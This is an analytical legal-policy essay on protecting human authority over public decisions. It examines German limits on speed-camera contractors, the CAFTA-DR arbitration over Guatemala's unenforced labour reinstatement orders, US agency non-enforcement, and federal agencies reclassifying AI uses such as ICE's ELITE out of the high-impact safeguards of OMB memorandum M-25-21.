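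The ban on sorting protects the official's say over which cases go forward. If a supplier removes cases before an official sees them, the official can decide only those that remain. AI software that ranks or filters cases could have the same effect.

The rule on pay deals with a different risk, which is that a firm paid more for each fine has a reason to find more offences, even if a public employee makes the final decision. The same concern applies to AI contractors in Medicare whose pay depends on how much treatment spending they prevent.

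The decree is less consistent about whether a person must be present. With most mobile devices, a responsible official must stay at the site for the whole measurement, even if the national measurement authority has approved the device for unattended use. But speed-measuring trailers can operate unattended. Hesse treats them like fixed cameras because they can monitor the same stretch of road for a long time. A state college that trains police and other officials normally has to approve the site in advance, but the state police can place a trailer at an unapproved site for up to 48 hours, at most twice in four weeks.

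This difference is defensible if the official's presence adds little to the accuracy of a well-tested device. An official at the roadside can notice a badly placed machine or a hidden sign, but cannot confirm a speed reading by watching the car. With trailers, officials instead approve the site beforehand and examine the evidence afterwards. This control would weaken if those checks became routine too. The journal Verkehrsjurist (2020) lists a Frankfurt case about false official certification, in which a contractor was given a blank measurement record. This is an extreme form of nominal sign-off, because the official's part was complete before there was any evidence to examine.

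### Binding the body or the function

The cases involve three ways of writing a rule, and each leaves a different route for outsourcing.

| What the rule does | Example | Effect of hiring a contractor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds a named public body | US privacy laws in Michaels's scenario | The rule does not apply to the contractor | Almost any contract can avoid it |
| Binds whoever performs a public function | Britain's Human Rights Act | The contractor should have to obey the rule | A court may define the function narrowly |
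| Reserves a function to public employees | Germany's Article 33(4) | The contractor's work cannot support a decision | Officials may give a contractor public status, or call a decision technical help |

A rule tied to a body makes it easier to tell who is covered. Birmingham City Council is clearly a public authority, while lawyers argued for years about whether care homes were. But such a rule is of little use to someone whose case a contractor handles. A rule tied to a function can protect that person if it identifies the function clearly. The phrase "functions of a public nature" left judges to decide what was public. The corrective provisions of 2008 and 2014 were clearer because they named the service and the public arrangements that brought it within the Act.

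Neither approach would be enough for a floor on human authority. If the floor bound only government agencies, an agency could buy finished decisions from a company. If it also bound the company, the company could have its own employee review them. That employee might have plenty of time and expertise but would answer to an employer with a financial interest in the result. A German-style reservation would keep the decision with a public employee, but it would need to name the acts that make up the decision, as Hesse's decree does. Otherwise the public employee could simply sign the decision after the contractor had chosen the cases, selected the evidence and recommended the outcome.

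A complete ban on contractors would go too far. Public authorities often need private firms to build and maintain their systems, and the German rules allow them to rent the equipment. The Hessian division of tasks is a workable model because an authority can check most of it from documents, including employment records, the terms of payment and the list of people who evaluated the evidence. It is much harder to tell from a file whether those people examined the cases properly.

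## Guatemala's labour law: keeping the rules and not enforcing them

Guatemala's labour code gives strong protection to workers who try to form a union. Once they have notified the authorities, their employer needs a court's permission to dismiss any of them. If it dismisses someone without permission, a judge must order reinstatement within 24 hours of the worker's complaint and fine the employer. The fine rises by half if the employer has not complied after seven days, and the judge must refer persistent disobedience for possible prosecution. Guatemala left these rules unchanged, but from 2006 onwards its labour courts ordered eight employers to take back dismissed workers and then failed to enforce the orders.

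The United States challenged this inaction under CAFTA-DR, its trade agreement with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, which took effect between the United States and Guatemala in July 2006. A country breaches the agreement's labour chapter if it fails to "effectively enforce its labor laws" through "a sustained or recurring course of action ..." that affects trade with another member country. This is a minimum duty rather than a true non-regression rule, because enforcement is judged against the country's current law, not against its past enforcement.

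Weakening a labour law carried less legal risk than not enforcing it. Paiement (2018), in *Leveraging Trade Agreements for Labor Law Enforcement*, explains that countries only had to "strive" not to weaken their labour laws. A government could therefore repeal a protection without having to defend itself before a panel. The duty to enforce existing laws was binding, though the only penalty was a fine.

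### Nine years from complaint to ruling

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained to the US Department of Labor. They alleged that Guatemalan officials often ignored violations their own inspectors had reported, that courts did not enforce reinstatement orders, and that the state had failed to investigate and prosecute the murders of union leaders.

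*In the Matter of Guatemala*, by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts the country's trade disputes, describes what followed. The United States asked for consultations in July 2010 and for an arbitration panel in August 2011. In April 2013 the two governments agreed on an 18-point plan that gave Guatemala six months to strengthen inspections, speed up penalties and improve the enforcement of court orders. The United States revived the case in September 2014 because it considered that Guatemala had not taken some critical steps. The panel, with one member chosen by each government and a jointly chosen chair, held a hearing in June 2015 and issued its report on 14 June 2017. According to Paiement, the case was the first labour complaint to go to arbitration under a free trade agreement.

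The United States alleged three groups of failures:

- **Court orders:** Courts did not make employers reinstate and compensate workers dismissed for union activity, or pay their fines.
- **Inspections:** Labour inspectors did not investigate complaints properly, or found violations and imposed no penalty.
- **Unions and conciliation:** Officials did not register unions or start conciliation within the legal time limits.

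The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *Final Report of the Panel* (2017) did not decide the claims about registration and conciliation. The panel had no jurisdiction over them because the United States had not mentioned them in its letter requesting the panel.

Evidence was hard to obtain. USTR's *Oral Statement by the United States* (2015) called collecting it "a monumental and unprecedented task" that had required courage from the witnesses. To protect them, the United States blacked out their names and other identifying details in their statements. The panel admitted the redacted statements but gave them less weight where no other document supported them.

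At the hearing, the United States counted at least 89 workers dismissed between 2008 and 2014 for forming a union and at least 111 for seeking conciliation. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders for 74 workers at eight workplaces. It could not use later events to establish a breach that did not exist when the United States requested the panel in August 2011. For one employer, the redactions also hid how many workers were still waiting to get their jobs back.

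### What the United States had to prove

The clause has four elements, and the United States had to establish each of them on the balance of probabilities.

The clause applied only to "labor laws", which the treaty defines for Guatemala as laws "enforceable by action of the executive body". Guatemala argued that the clause therefore did not cover its courts. The panel disagreed, because the definition only identifies which laws count, and a law that officials can enforce is still a labour law when courts also enforce it. On Guatemala's reading, a government could have avoided the clause by leaving enforcement to its courts.

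The United States also had to show that enforcement was ineffective. Its lawyers argued that a government must end unlawful conduct, but the panel thought this came close to demanding perfect compliance, which no country could achieve. The panel asked instead whether enforcement was reliable enough for employers generally to comply and to expect their competitors to do the same. It added that high compliance does not prove good enforcement, since a law that requires little of employers seldom needs enforcing. Guatemala's courts failed this more lenient test. At one company, ITM, dock workers were still waiting for reinstatement six years after the courts had ordered it.

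A "course" of inaction requires failures that are similar enough, and close enough in time or place, to form a line of connected behaviour. The panel held that no one had to prove intent, rejecting Guatemala's argument that a "course" meant a deliberate policy. The number of failures matters less than their context. For example, the panel said that if an inspectorate handles 20,000 complaints a year and is slow to respond to 30 of them, those might be only isolated lapses.

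The panel called it a close question whether Guatemala's failures formed a course of action or inaction. The failures were alike, and judges had not followed the labour code's precise instructions, but the panel thought 74 workers at eight workplaces over about five years was a small number. It left the question open and assumed for the sake of argument that a course existed, because the United States was going to lose on trade anyway.

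The treaty excuses inaction that reflects a reasonable use of discretion or a good-faith decision to spend limited resources elsewhere. The panel held that a government relying on this excuse must prove it, since a foreign complainant would rarely see the internal records. This ruling helps future complainants, and the earlier cases support placing the burden of proof the same way for any fall in protection.

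The remaining element was an effect on trade, which each side defined differently.

| | What counts as "affecting trade" | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Any change in competition, including any labour cost that an exporter avoids | Almost every failure involving an exporter would qualify |
| Guatemala | A change in prices or in the volume of trade | Exchange rates and other costs can hide the effect |
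| Panel | Some competitive advantage for an employer engaged in trade | Someone must show that the saving was large enough to matter |

The panel asked, in three steps, whether the employer exported to another treaty country or competed with imports from one, how the lack of enforcement affected that employer, and whether that effect was enough to give the employer an advantage. The advantage did not need to be large or precisely measured, and the panel was willing to infer it from the circumstances.

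### One effect on trade, but not a course

The United States met this test for only one of the eight employers.

| Employer | What the panel found | How long the orders went unenforced | Effect on trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITM, NEPORSA, ODIVESA and RTM, which load ships at Port Quetzal | Groups of workers not reinstated | From about 15 months to six years | Not proven: no evidence that exporters paid lower fees |
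| Avandia, clothing | Seven of nine dismissed union leaders not reinstated | Nine months | Proven |
| Fribo, clothing | 15 workers reinstated late, seven of them without back pay | About three months for the jobs | Not proven: no evidence that the delay hindered organising |
| Alianza, clothing | One worker not reinstated, though the United States alleged 33 | About four years | Not proven: one dismissal need not deter a whole workforce |
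| Solesa, rubber | Two workers not reinstated | About three years | Not proven: no adequate evidence that Solesa exported to a treaty country |

Avandia dismissed the entire provisional committee of a new union just as the workers tried to start collective bargaining. The panel had no testimony about the effect on the other employees, but concluded that they almost certainly understood the dismissals as a warning. For a substantial period, Avandia no longer faced the risk of having to bargain with a union, which gave it a competitive advantage.

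For the port companies, this test depended on the port's pricing, which was far removed from the situation of the dockers, some of whom had waited six years for their jobs. The companies did not compete with foreign ports, so the United States argued that their cheaper labour reduced costs for the exporters who used them. The panel would have inferred this if the companies had competed for customers, but they worked under contract to a quasi-governmental body that ran the port. The record did not show how that body set fees, whether the companies kept the savings, or how much loading contributed to an exporter's total costs.

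The panel then held that the same failures had to satisfy every element. The eight cases might have amounted to a course of inaction, but the United States had not shown that it affected trade. Avandia's case did affect trade, but one case could not be a recurring course, and the panel had too little information about the court's conduct to call that conduct a sustained course. The panel therefore found no breach of the treaty by Guatemala.

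The panel said a complainant could also win by showing that enforcement failures were so frequent and well known that other employers started breaking the law, expecting no consequences. Those employers' combined savings can affect trade even if no single case does. The United States claimed this had happened but offered no evidence that other employers had even heard of these cases.

The claim about inspections failed earlier. The United States said that workers from 70 coffee farms had filed more than 80 complaints since 2006, and that inspectors had asked workers to pay for petrol or met them only in front of managers. Most of the allegations about other workplaces concerned events after August 2011. Among the earlier allegations, the panel found only one proven failure, when officials did not penalise Fribo for obstructing inspections in September 2007.

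### Whether the panel was right

American officials and labour advocates objected strongly. *USTR faults panel for 'incorrectly' concluding Guatemala labor violations did not affect trade* (Leonard, 2017) reported the US trade office's view that the panel had misjudged the effect on trade. Richard Neal, then the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for trade, said in a statement that the panel "simply got it wrong" and had cast doubt on many other treaty obligations (Office of Richard Neal, 2017).

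The International Labor Rights Forum's *Labor Experts Censure “Wrong Turn” in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* summarises a more specific criticism by the labour lawyers Gottwald, Vogt and Compa. They argued that the panel had demanded proof of a price advantage, which no one could obtain without the power to compel companies to produce documents. This overstates what the panel required. The panel rejected a price test for much the same reason, noting that it could not order disclosure, and it found an advantage at Avandia without seeing any company records.

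Their criticism is stronger for the port, where the missing evidence concerned private costs and contracts. At Fribo, the panel wanted to hear from workers or union officials about how the delay had affected organising. The United States already had statements from workers there and could have asked them. The three lawyers also faulted the United States for leaving out evidence of death threats and killings of trade unionists, a central part of the 2008 complaint. That evidence might have helped show why even a few unpunished dismissals would frighten a workforce.

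The panel's reading of the text is the most convincing of the three. On the American view, the words "affecting trade" would exclude little more than employers, such as government offices, that sell nothing abroad. The panel pointed out that NAFTA's labour side agreement had used the broader phrase "trade-related", so the drafters knew how to write a broader rule. Paiement, who regrets the outcome, concedes that the treaty's wording "arguably necessitated" the panel's interpretation. The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's covering letter, *Presentation of the Final Report* (2017), records a unanimous decision, so the member chosen by the United States agreed with it.

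Guatemala's law firm, Akin Gump, welcomed the ruling for clarifying the legal standard, as the trade newsletter WTTL (2017) reported. The ruling did clarify the standard, but that standard suits a trade agreement better than a protection for workers. The more a clause depends on an effect beyond the failure to enforce, the more law a government can leave unenforced without breaching it. A duty to enforce human review of benefit decisions would be similarly weak if a claimant first had to prove that the lack of review had affected competition or public spending.

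### Repairs in later treaties

In May 2007, before the ruling, the Bush administration and leaders of both parties in Congress agreed on a template for pending trade agreements that addressed some of these problems. Paiement reports that it prohibited countries from lowering labour standards, limited their use of enforcement discretion as an excuse, and gave labour disputes the same procedures and penalties as commercial ones. The template came too late to apply to CAFTA-DR.

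When the ruling became public, *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report*, a post on a trade-law blog, asked whether Democrats would now insist on labour clauses that were easier to enforce. They did so in 2019, when the Trump administration needed their votes in the House for the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement. The amended treaty keeps both phrases that had caused trouble in Guatemala's case, but changes what they require:

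- **Trade:** A panel must presume that a failure affects trade or investment unless the accused government proves otherwise. It is enough that the failure involves a business whose goods or services cross the border or compete with those that do.
- **Course:** Failures are "recurring" if they happen repeatedly and are related or the same in nature. An isolated case still does not count.

These changes would probably have reversed the result on the court orders. Guatemala would have had to prove that the failures at its clothing factories did not affect trade, and the panel would have had to decide whether the eight cases formed a course. They look "the same in nature", since in each case a court did not enforce a reinstatement order. The presumption would not have changed the result on the inspections claim, where the United States had proved only one failure.

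The treaty also created the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, a complaint procedure for individual workplaces that does not require proof of a course of inaction. It covers the rights to organise and bargain collectively, mainly in Mexican factories, mines and service businesses that trade with the United States or compete with American firms. When the United States believes a workplace is denying these rights, it can ask Mexico to investigate. Mexico has ten days to decide whether to do so and 45 days to complete its review. If the two governments cannot agree on a remedy, a panel can examine the case, and the United States can eventually withdraw tariff benefits from that workplace's goods or, after repeated violations, refuse them entry.

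This puts pressure on the employer that gains from the lack of enforcement, instead of fining a government years later. The United States first used the procedure in May 2021, over a disputed union vote at General Motors' truck plant in Silao. In August, workers there rejected their old union's contract, and in February 2022 they elected an independent union with about three quarters of the vote. By January 2025 the United States had used the procedure more than 30 times.

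The procedure allows a complaint against an American workplace only if the workplace is already under an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, so it protects far fewer workers in the United States than in Mexico. In April 2024 the first panel to rule under the procedure decided that it had no jurisdiction over a complaint about the San Martín mine, where a strike had begun in 2007 under Mexico's older labour law. The procedure also depends on the treaty, which the three governments wrote to expire in 2036 unless they all agreed to extend it. They scheduled their first joint review for July 2026.

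The post-Brexit agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom treats failure to enforce as one way of lowering protection below the level of December 2020, so a government cannot defend itself by pointing to an unchanged statute. It does not require a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction, which should make a single serious failure easier to challenge. But it still requires an effect on trade or investment and has no American-style presumption of one. A complainant would therefore face much of the difficulty that defeated the United States. It would also have to show how well the other side enforced its law in 2020, and few governments keep records that would settle that comparison.

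### When an agency announces that it will not apply a rule

Guatemala never announced that its courts would stop enforcing reinstatement orders, so the United States had to piece together a pattern from individual cases. An agency can also put non-enforcement in writing, as the US Department of Labor's Wage and Hour Division did on 1 May 2025 when it told its investigators to stop applying the department's 2024 rule on who counts as an employee.

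The rule interprets the Fair Labor Standards Act, which guarantees a minimum wage and overtime pay to employees but not to independent contractors. A delivery driver whom an investigator treats as a contractor therefore loses both. Under the bulletin, investigators returned to earlier standards, which were more favourable to employers. The 2024 rule formally remained in force, but the department's investigators could now treat some workers as contractors, so weaker enforcement had the same result as reclassification.

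Reed Shaw, policy counsel at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, calls this "an effective repeal". He argues that the department broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The department's only explanation was that it was reconsidering the rule, which Shaw argues does not justify abandoning it in the meantime. It also did not consult the public, although it had done so before issuing the rule.

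The argument about reasons is better. The Biden administration had described the 2024 rule as interpretive, and the Act does not require public consultation for interpretive rules. Shaw quotes the Supreme Court's statement that agencies must repeal a rule by the same procedures they used to issue it. But that statement comes from *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), where the Court held that the Labor Department could change an interpretive rule without consulting the public.

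Before reaching either argument, a court would have to decide whether it could review the bulletin at all. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. It gave several reasons:

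- An agency cannot pursue every violation, and it knows better than a judge how to use its staff and which cases it can win.
- An agency that does nothing is not using its power to coerce anyone, so a court has no official act to examine.
- Prosecutors have long had a similar freedom to decide whom to charge.

These reasons fit a decision about one case better than a general instruction. An order to ignore a rule everywhere does not depend on the evidence against any one employer, and it gives a court a definite text to review. The Court left room for this distinction by not deciding whether courts could review policies so extreme that an agency abdicates its legal duties. Justice William Brennan wrote separately that courts might still review a refusal to enforce a valid regulation. The Labor Department could answer that it had not abdicated its duties, because its investigators still enforced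 the Act under an older test.

A challenger must also show a personal injury that a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not challenge federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest, because people generally have no legal right to have the government prosecute someone else. Workers who lose wages have a more direct injury than the states did, but they would still have to show that the bulletin caused it.

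American courts thus start from the opposite presumption to the panel's in the Guatemala case. Under CAFTA-DR, a government must justify its inaction once a complainant has proved a damaging pattern of it, whereas under *Heckler* the challenger must first persuade the court that the court may ask for a justification. An agency that told its inspectors to ignore a rule requiring human review of automated decisions would benefit from the *Heckler* presumption.

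Employees can partly get around the problem because the Fair Labor Standards Act lets them sue their employers directly. The bulletin left the 2024 rule in force for private lawsuits, in which judges interpret the Act for themselves. But a worker owed a few hundred dollars may not find a lawyer, and many low-paid workers depend on the department's investigators to recover their wages.

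## US federal agencies: reclassifying AI uses out of the high-impact category

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, requires federal agencies to apply safeguards to their "high-impact" AI but lets each agency decide which of its uses have a high impact. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025. An agency can avoid the safeguards by deciding that a use is not high-impact, with much the same result as when the Labor Department told its investigators to stop applying a rule that was still in force.

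M-25-21 is executive policy, and it sets a minimum standard rather than a non-regression rule. Congress required OMB to issue guidance on federal AI, but OMB can replace this memorandum with a later one, as it replaced the Biden administration's version after about a year. OMB wrote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an agency's AI would have to rely on some other law.

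### The label and the three exits

AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that have a legal, binding, material or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes are high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, tracking vehicles in public places, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, diagnosing patients, deciding who gets benefits, detecting fraud and screening job applicants.

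An agency must follow seven practices for each high-impact use:

- **Before deployment:** It tests the system and completes an impact assessment, which an employee who did not help develop the system must review.
- **During use:** It monitors the system for harm, trains the operators, and provides suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- **For the people affected:** It offers a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and invites feedback from users and the public.

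Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from the seven practices. Other agencies can avoid the practices in three ways.

| Exit | Who approves it | Conditions | Practices that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination that a presumed use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official" | Written notice to the agency's chief AI officer; a public summary with reasons | None |
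| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A written risk assessment showing that a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations; yearly renewal; a report to OMB within 30 days; a public summary with reasons | All those not waived |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration; a choice for individuals to opt in or out, when possible | All, but only "where practicable" |

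A determination that an AI use is not high-impact removes every required practice, and it is easier to obtain than a waiver, which may remove only one. The chief AI officer can reverse a determination at any time, but is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

Agencies have hardly used the waiver. In autumn 2025, 17 of 20 published compliance plans described a procedure for granting waivers, but none reported granting one, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. In April 2026, the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It had excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, but it had also labelled the tool not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary.

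### What counts as "a principal basis"

Most of the disputed exemptions depend on the phrase "a principal basis", which was in the Biden administration's memorandum before it appeared in M-25-21. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an analysis from early 2025, points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already adopted a narrower reading. It first presumed that all its uses of AI in immigration affected people's rights, then withdrew that label from many. One exempted system watches the border and distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. DHS reasoned that an agent reviews the output before acting, but the system's purpose is to start the process that leads to someone's detention.

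The Trump administration made a less noticeable change to the presumption. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study, says that in 2024 agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. M-25-21 presumes a listed use to be high-impact only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. Read literally, this is circular, because a use must meet the central part of the definition before it is presumed to meet the definition. Agencies have generally treated the list as a set of subjects, but an official can still rebut the presumption by writing that the AI only supports a decision.

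Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision-making process at all. That test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many search and transcription tools unless OMB combined it with a threshold for how much the tool can affect the outcome.

### What agencies reported

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. For 2025, 41 agencies listed 3,611 uses and labelled 445 of them high-impact. They placed another 110 in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In these two groups together, agencies had exempted about one use in five:

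110 ÷ (445 + 110) = about 20 per cent

DHS exempted a much larger share, 47 per cent. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported that the department's January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Many of the 46 belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

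In 2024, agencies labelled 16.5 per cent of their reported AI uses as affecting rights or safety. In 2025, under the newer high-impact label, the share was 12.3 per cent. This fall is weak evidence of reclassification, because the number of uses given these labels rose from 351 to 445. NASA's reported uses also rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of the 425 was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent.

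Brookings compared the two inventories more reliably by matching more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Eight others gained the label. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies therefore kept most flagged uses in the category when the definition changed, but they removed four for every one they added.

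Keeping the high-impact label did not guarantee that a use had the required safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data, counts only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses as having an established appeal process. The entry is blank for another 317, but those uses may still have an appeal process. Many may not have needed an entry, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires safeguard details only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

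### ELITE and the argument that AI only assists

ICE's ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, is one of the 46 exempted DHS uses. The data company Palantir supplies it, and ICE put it into operation in June 2025. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes how it works:

1. A language model reads documents such as criminal records and warrants, and extracts addresses from them.
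2. ELITE adds the addresses to leads about people whom ICE may want to arrest.
3. Officers review the leads, decide which ones to act on, and share them with other offices to coordinate operations.

DHS justifies the exemption by saying that the AI's output is "limited to normalized address data", that officers check it before deciding what to do, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

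The first reason has some merit, because M-25-21 applies only to the part of a system that uses AI, and extracting an address is a narrow clerical task. But DHS also describes the outputs as "enriched leads", and an address can determine which home officers visit. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that ICE uses ELITE to identify targets and direct enforcement activity with the help of "confidence scores". If AI produces those scores, the department's description is incomplete. If the scores come from fixed rules written by programmers, they fall outside OMB's definition of AI, however much they influence an arrest. An agency can therefore make a powerful tool look minor by describing only its AI component.

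The argument from human review is weaker. OMB states in M-25-21 that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and oversight is one of the seven practices that the label requires. If an agency can escape the label by pointing to a human reviewer, it no longer has to train that reviewer, assess the system or offer an appeal under the memorandum. It then relies on the review without the duties that would help to show whether the review works. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the department's defence a fallacy, and the Just Security analysis notes that people tend to defer to automated outputs. Neither point proves that ICE officers approve ELITE's leads without thinking, which would take records of how often they reject a lead and how long they spend on each one.

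Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE. That assessment might have told the public more about the tool.

Reviewers can also leave after an agency has relied on them. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An exemption that depends on human review ought to lapse when the reviewers leave, but M-25-21 does not require agencies to recheck their determinations and requires a yearly check only for waivers. The exemption in European law for AI that performs preparatory tasks raises a similar problem.

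### Changes around the April deadline

Several agencies relabeled AI uses as the deadline passed. The table combines April changes, reported in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, with July revisions by DHS, reported in its *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

| Agency and use | Change in 2026 | Reason reported |
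|---|---|---|
| Energy: two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot | High-impact to not high-impact | None |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): records management | High-impact to not high-impact | Only a general statement about checking risk levels |
| Veterans Affairs: four uses | Deployed to pre-deployment or retired | None |
| CBP: Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | High-impact to presumed but determined not; safeguard entries erased | None |
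| ICE: License Plate Capture and Analysis | Deployed to pilot; safeguard entries erased | None |
| Citizenship and Immigration Services: Consular Consolidated Database | High-impact to presumed but determined not | It works as an advanced search of visa data and is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Transportation Security Administration: Answer Engine, a screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None, but DHS described the safeguards |

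The reclassification of the traveller identity tool is the hardest of these to defend. CBP had filled in the safeguard entries for it, then removed them when it lowered the label. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," said Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Bowman may be overstating this, since erasing a public entry does not mean that CBP destroyed the underlying assessments or stopped following the practices. OMB's form also requires those entries only for deployed high-impact uses, so CBP may have cleared them because they no longer applied. Neither possibility explains why CBP published no reasons for the lower label. M-25-21 requires a public summary and justification of each determination, though OMB's reporting instructions list no field for one. DHS had such a field and used it for ELITE.

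ICE's licence-plate tool had been operational since September 2025. Its erased entries had all read "in-progress", which showed only that ICE had not finished the required work. Once ICE reclassified the tool as a pilot, it no longer had to meet the deadline. M-25-21 sets no maximum length or size for a pilot, and drivers have little choice about whether a camera reads their plates. The new status is correct if ICE reduced the tool to a small trial, but if ICE kept using it as before, it changed the label to avoid the deadline. The inventory has no usage data that would show which happened.

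ICE's status labels have also understated use. The agency listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, then in July 2026 gave its starting date as June 2025. Officers had been using this high-impact tool for about a year before the public inventory showed it was in use.

The Energy Department's change likely has an innocent explanation. Copilot is a general office assistant, and most of its uses, such as drafting emails, involve no decisions about anyone's rights. EPA's records system may be similar, so the original high-impact label could have been a mistake in both cases. But Copilot can also summarise a personnel file or an application, so whether it is high-impact depends on how the laboratory lets people use it. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

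The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It returned four others to an earlier stage or retired them, as OMB told agencies to do with systems that were not ready. Those changes count as compliance if the department actually switched the four systems off.

Other agencies missed the deadline. DHS and the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no updates when FedScoop published its April report. Earlier in the year, Weslan Hansen of the trade publication MeriTalk found that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. DHS filled in most of its missing entries in July, three months late. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had happened with those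 systems in the meantime. The memorandum required agencies to stop using them but set no penalty for continuing, so a late agency could wait. This resembles enforcement retreat more than reclassification.

### New guidance on hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, published the most detailed official interpretation of "a principal basis" so far. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises agencies that several common uses of AI are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, screening résumés and summarising candidates. OPM consulted OMB, but the advice is not an official OMB ruling, and each agency must still make its own determination.

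OPM asks whether the AI's output or the official's own judgment justifies a decision. An official who reads the application, checks it against the job requirements and records independent reasons has made the decision, even if an AI summary was available. If the official merely approves the AI's result, OPM says the output is a principal basis for the decision "notwithstanding the nominal review step", and the agency must treat the use as high-impact. This rule is much better than DHS's reasoning for ELITE because it explicitly rejects nominal sign-off and depends on what reviewers do.

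OPM's test is hard to apply to large numbers of applicants. OPM considers even AI that scores or ranks candidates not to be high-impact, provided that an official can trace each score to the hiring plan and the applicant's answers, and certifies the result. If 400 people apply and the official has ten hours for the review, each application gets 90 seconds, which is too little to read the source documents and reach an independent view. The official will have to rely on the AI for most applications, which should make the use high-impact under OPM's own test. An agency that complied fully would lose much of the time it hoped to save, so it has a reason to document a more careful review than it carries out.

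OPM anticipates some of this and asks agencies to check accuracy by sampling, especially for decisions that would eliminate a candidate, and to revisit a determination if audits show that the review is not working. Laws on veterans' preference, disability and privacy still apply. But an exempt use does not need the independent impact assessment that might reveal the problem sooner.

OPM's chief information officer blames excessive caution for the slow uptake of AI. Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, writes that agencies assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact, and that staff avoided it because they would be blamed for misuse while others enjoyed the benefits. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. The complaint about excessive caution is reasonable for drafting a job advertisement, which an official can easily correct before anyone applies. It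 is less convincing for résumé screening, where a rejected candidate may never learn that the software missed a qualification. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the memo's clearer instructions but objected that a tool's recommendation could weigh heavily in an employment decision without triggering any of the safeguards. OPM also reminds agencies that the high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption", which weakens the case for avoiding the label.

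### What the inventories can and cannot prove

The record does not show a uniform effort to escape the rules. DHS kept the high-impact label on Mobile Fortify, its much-criticised app for identifying people in the street by face or fingerprint, although ICE had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process by January 2026. ICE later retired two other high-impact tools, a résumé screener for job applicants and the Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely immigrants awaiting a decision were to abscond. Officials also sometimes correct a label in the more protective direction, as they did when they upgraded Answer Engine, though DHS treated an appeal process as "not applicable" to it. Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

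A very broad high-impact label has its own drawbacks. The Labor Department's only high-impact use is a tool that removes personal information from documents. If staff have to test, assess and monitor hundreds of minor tools, they have less time for the few that affect whether someone is arrested or loses benefits. They may also come to treat the assessments as a formality.

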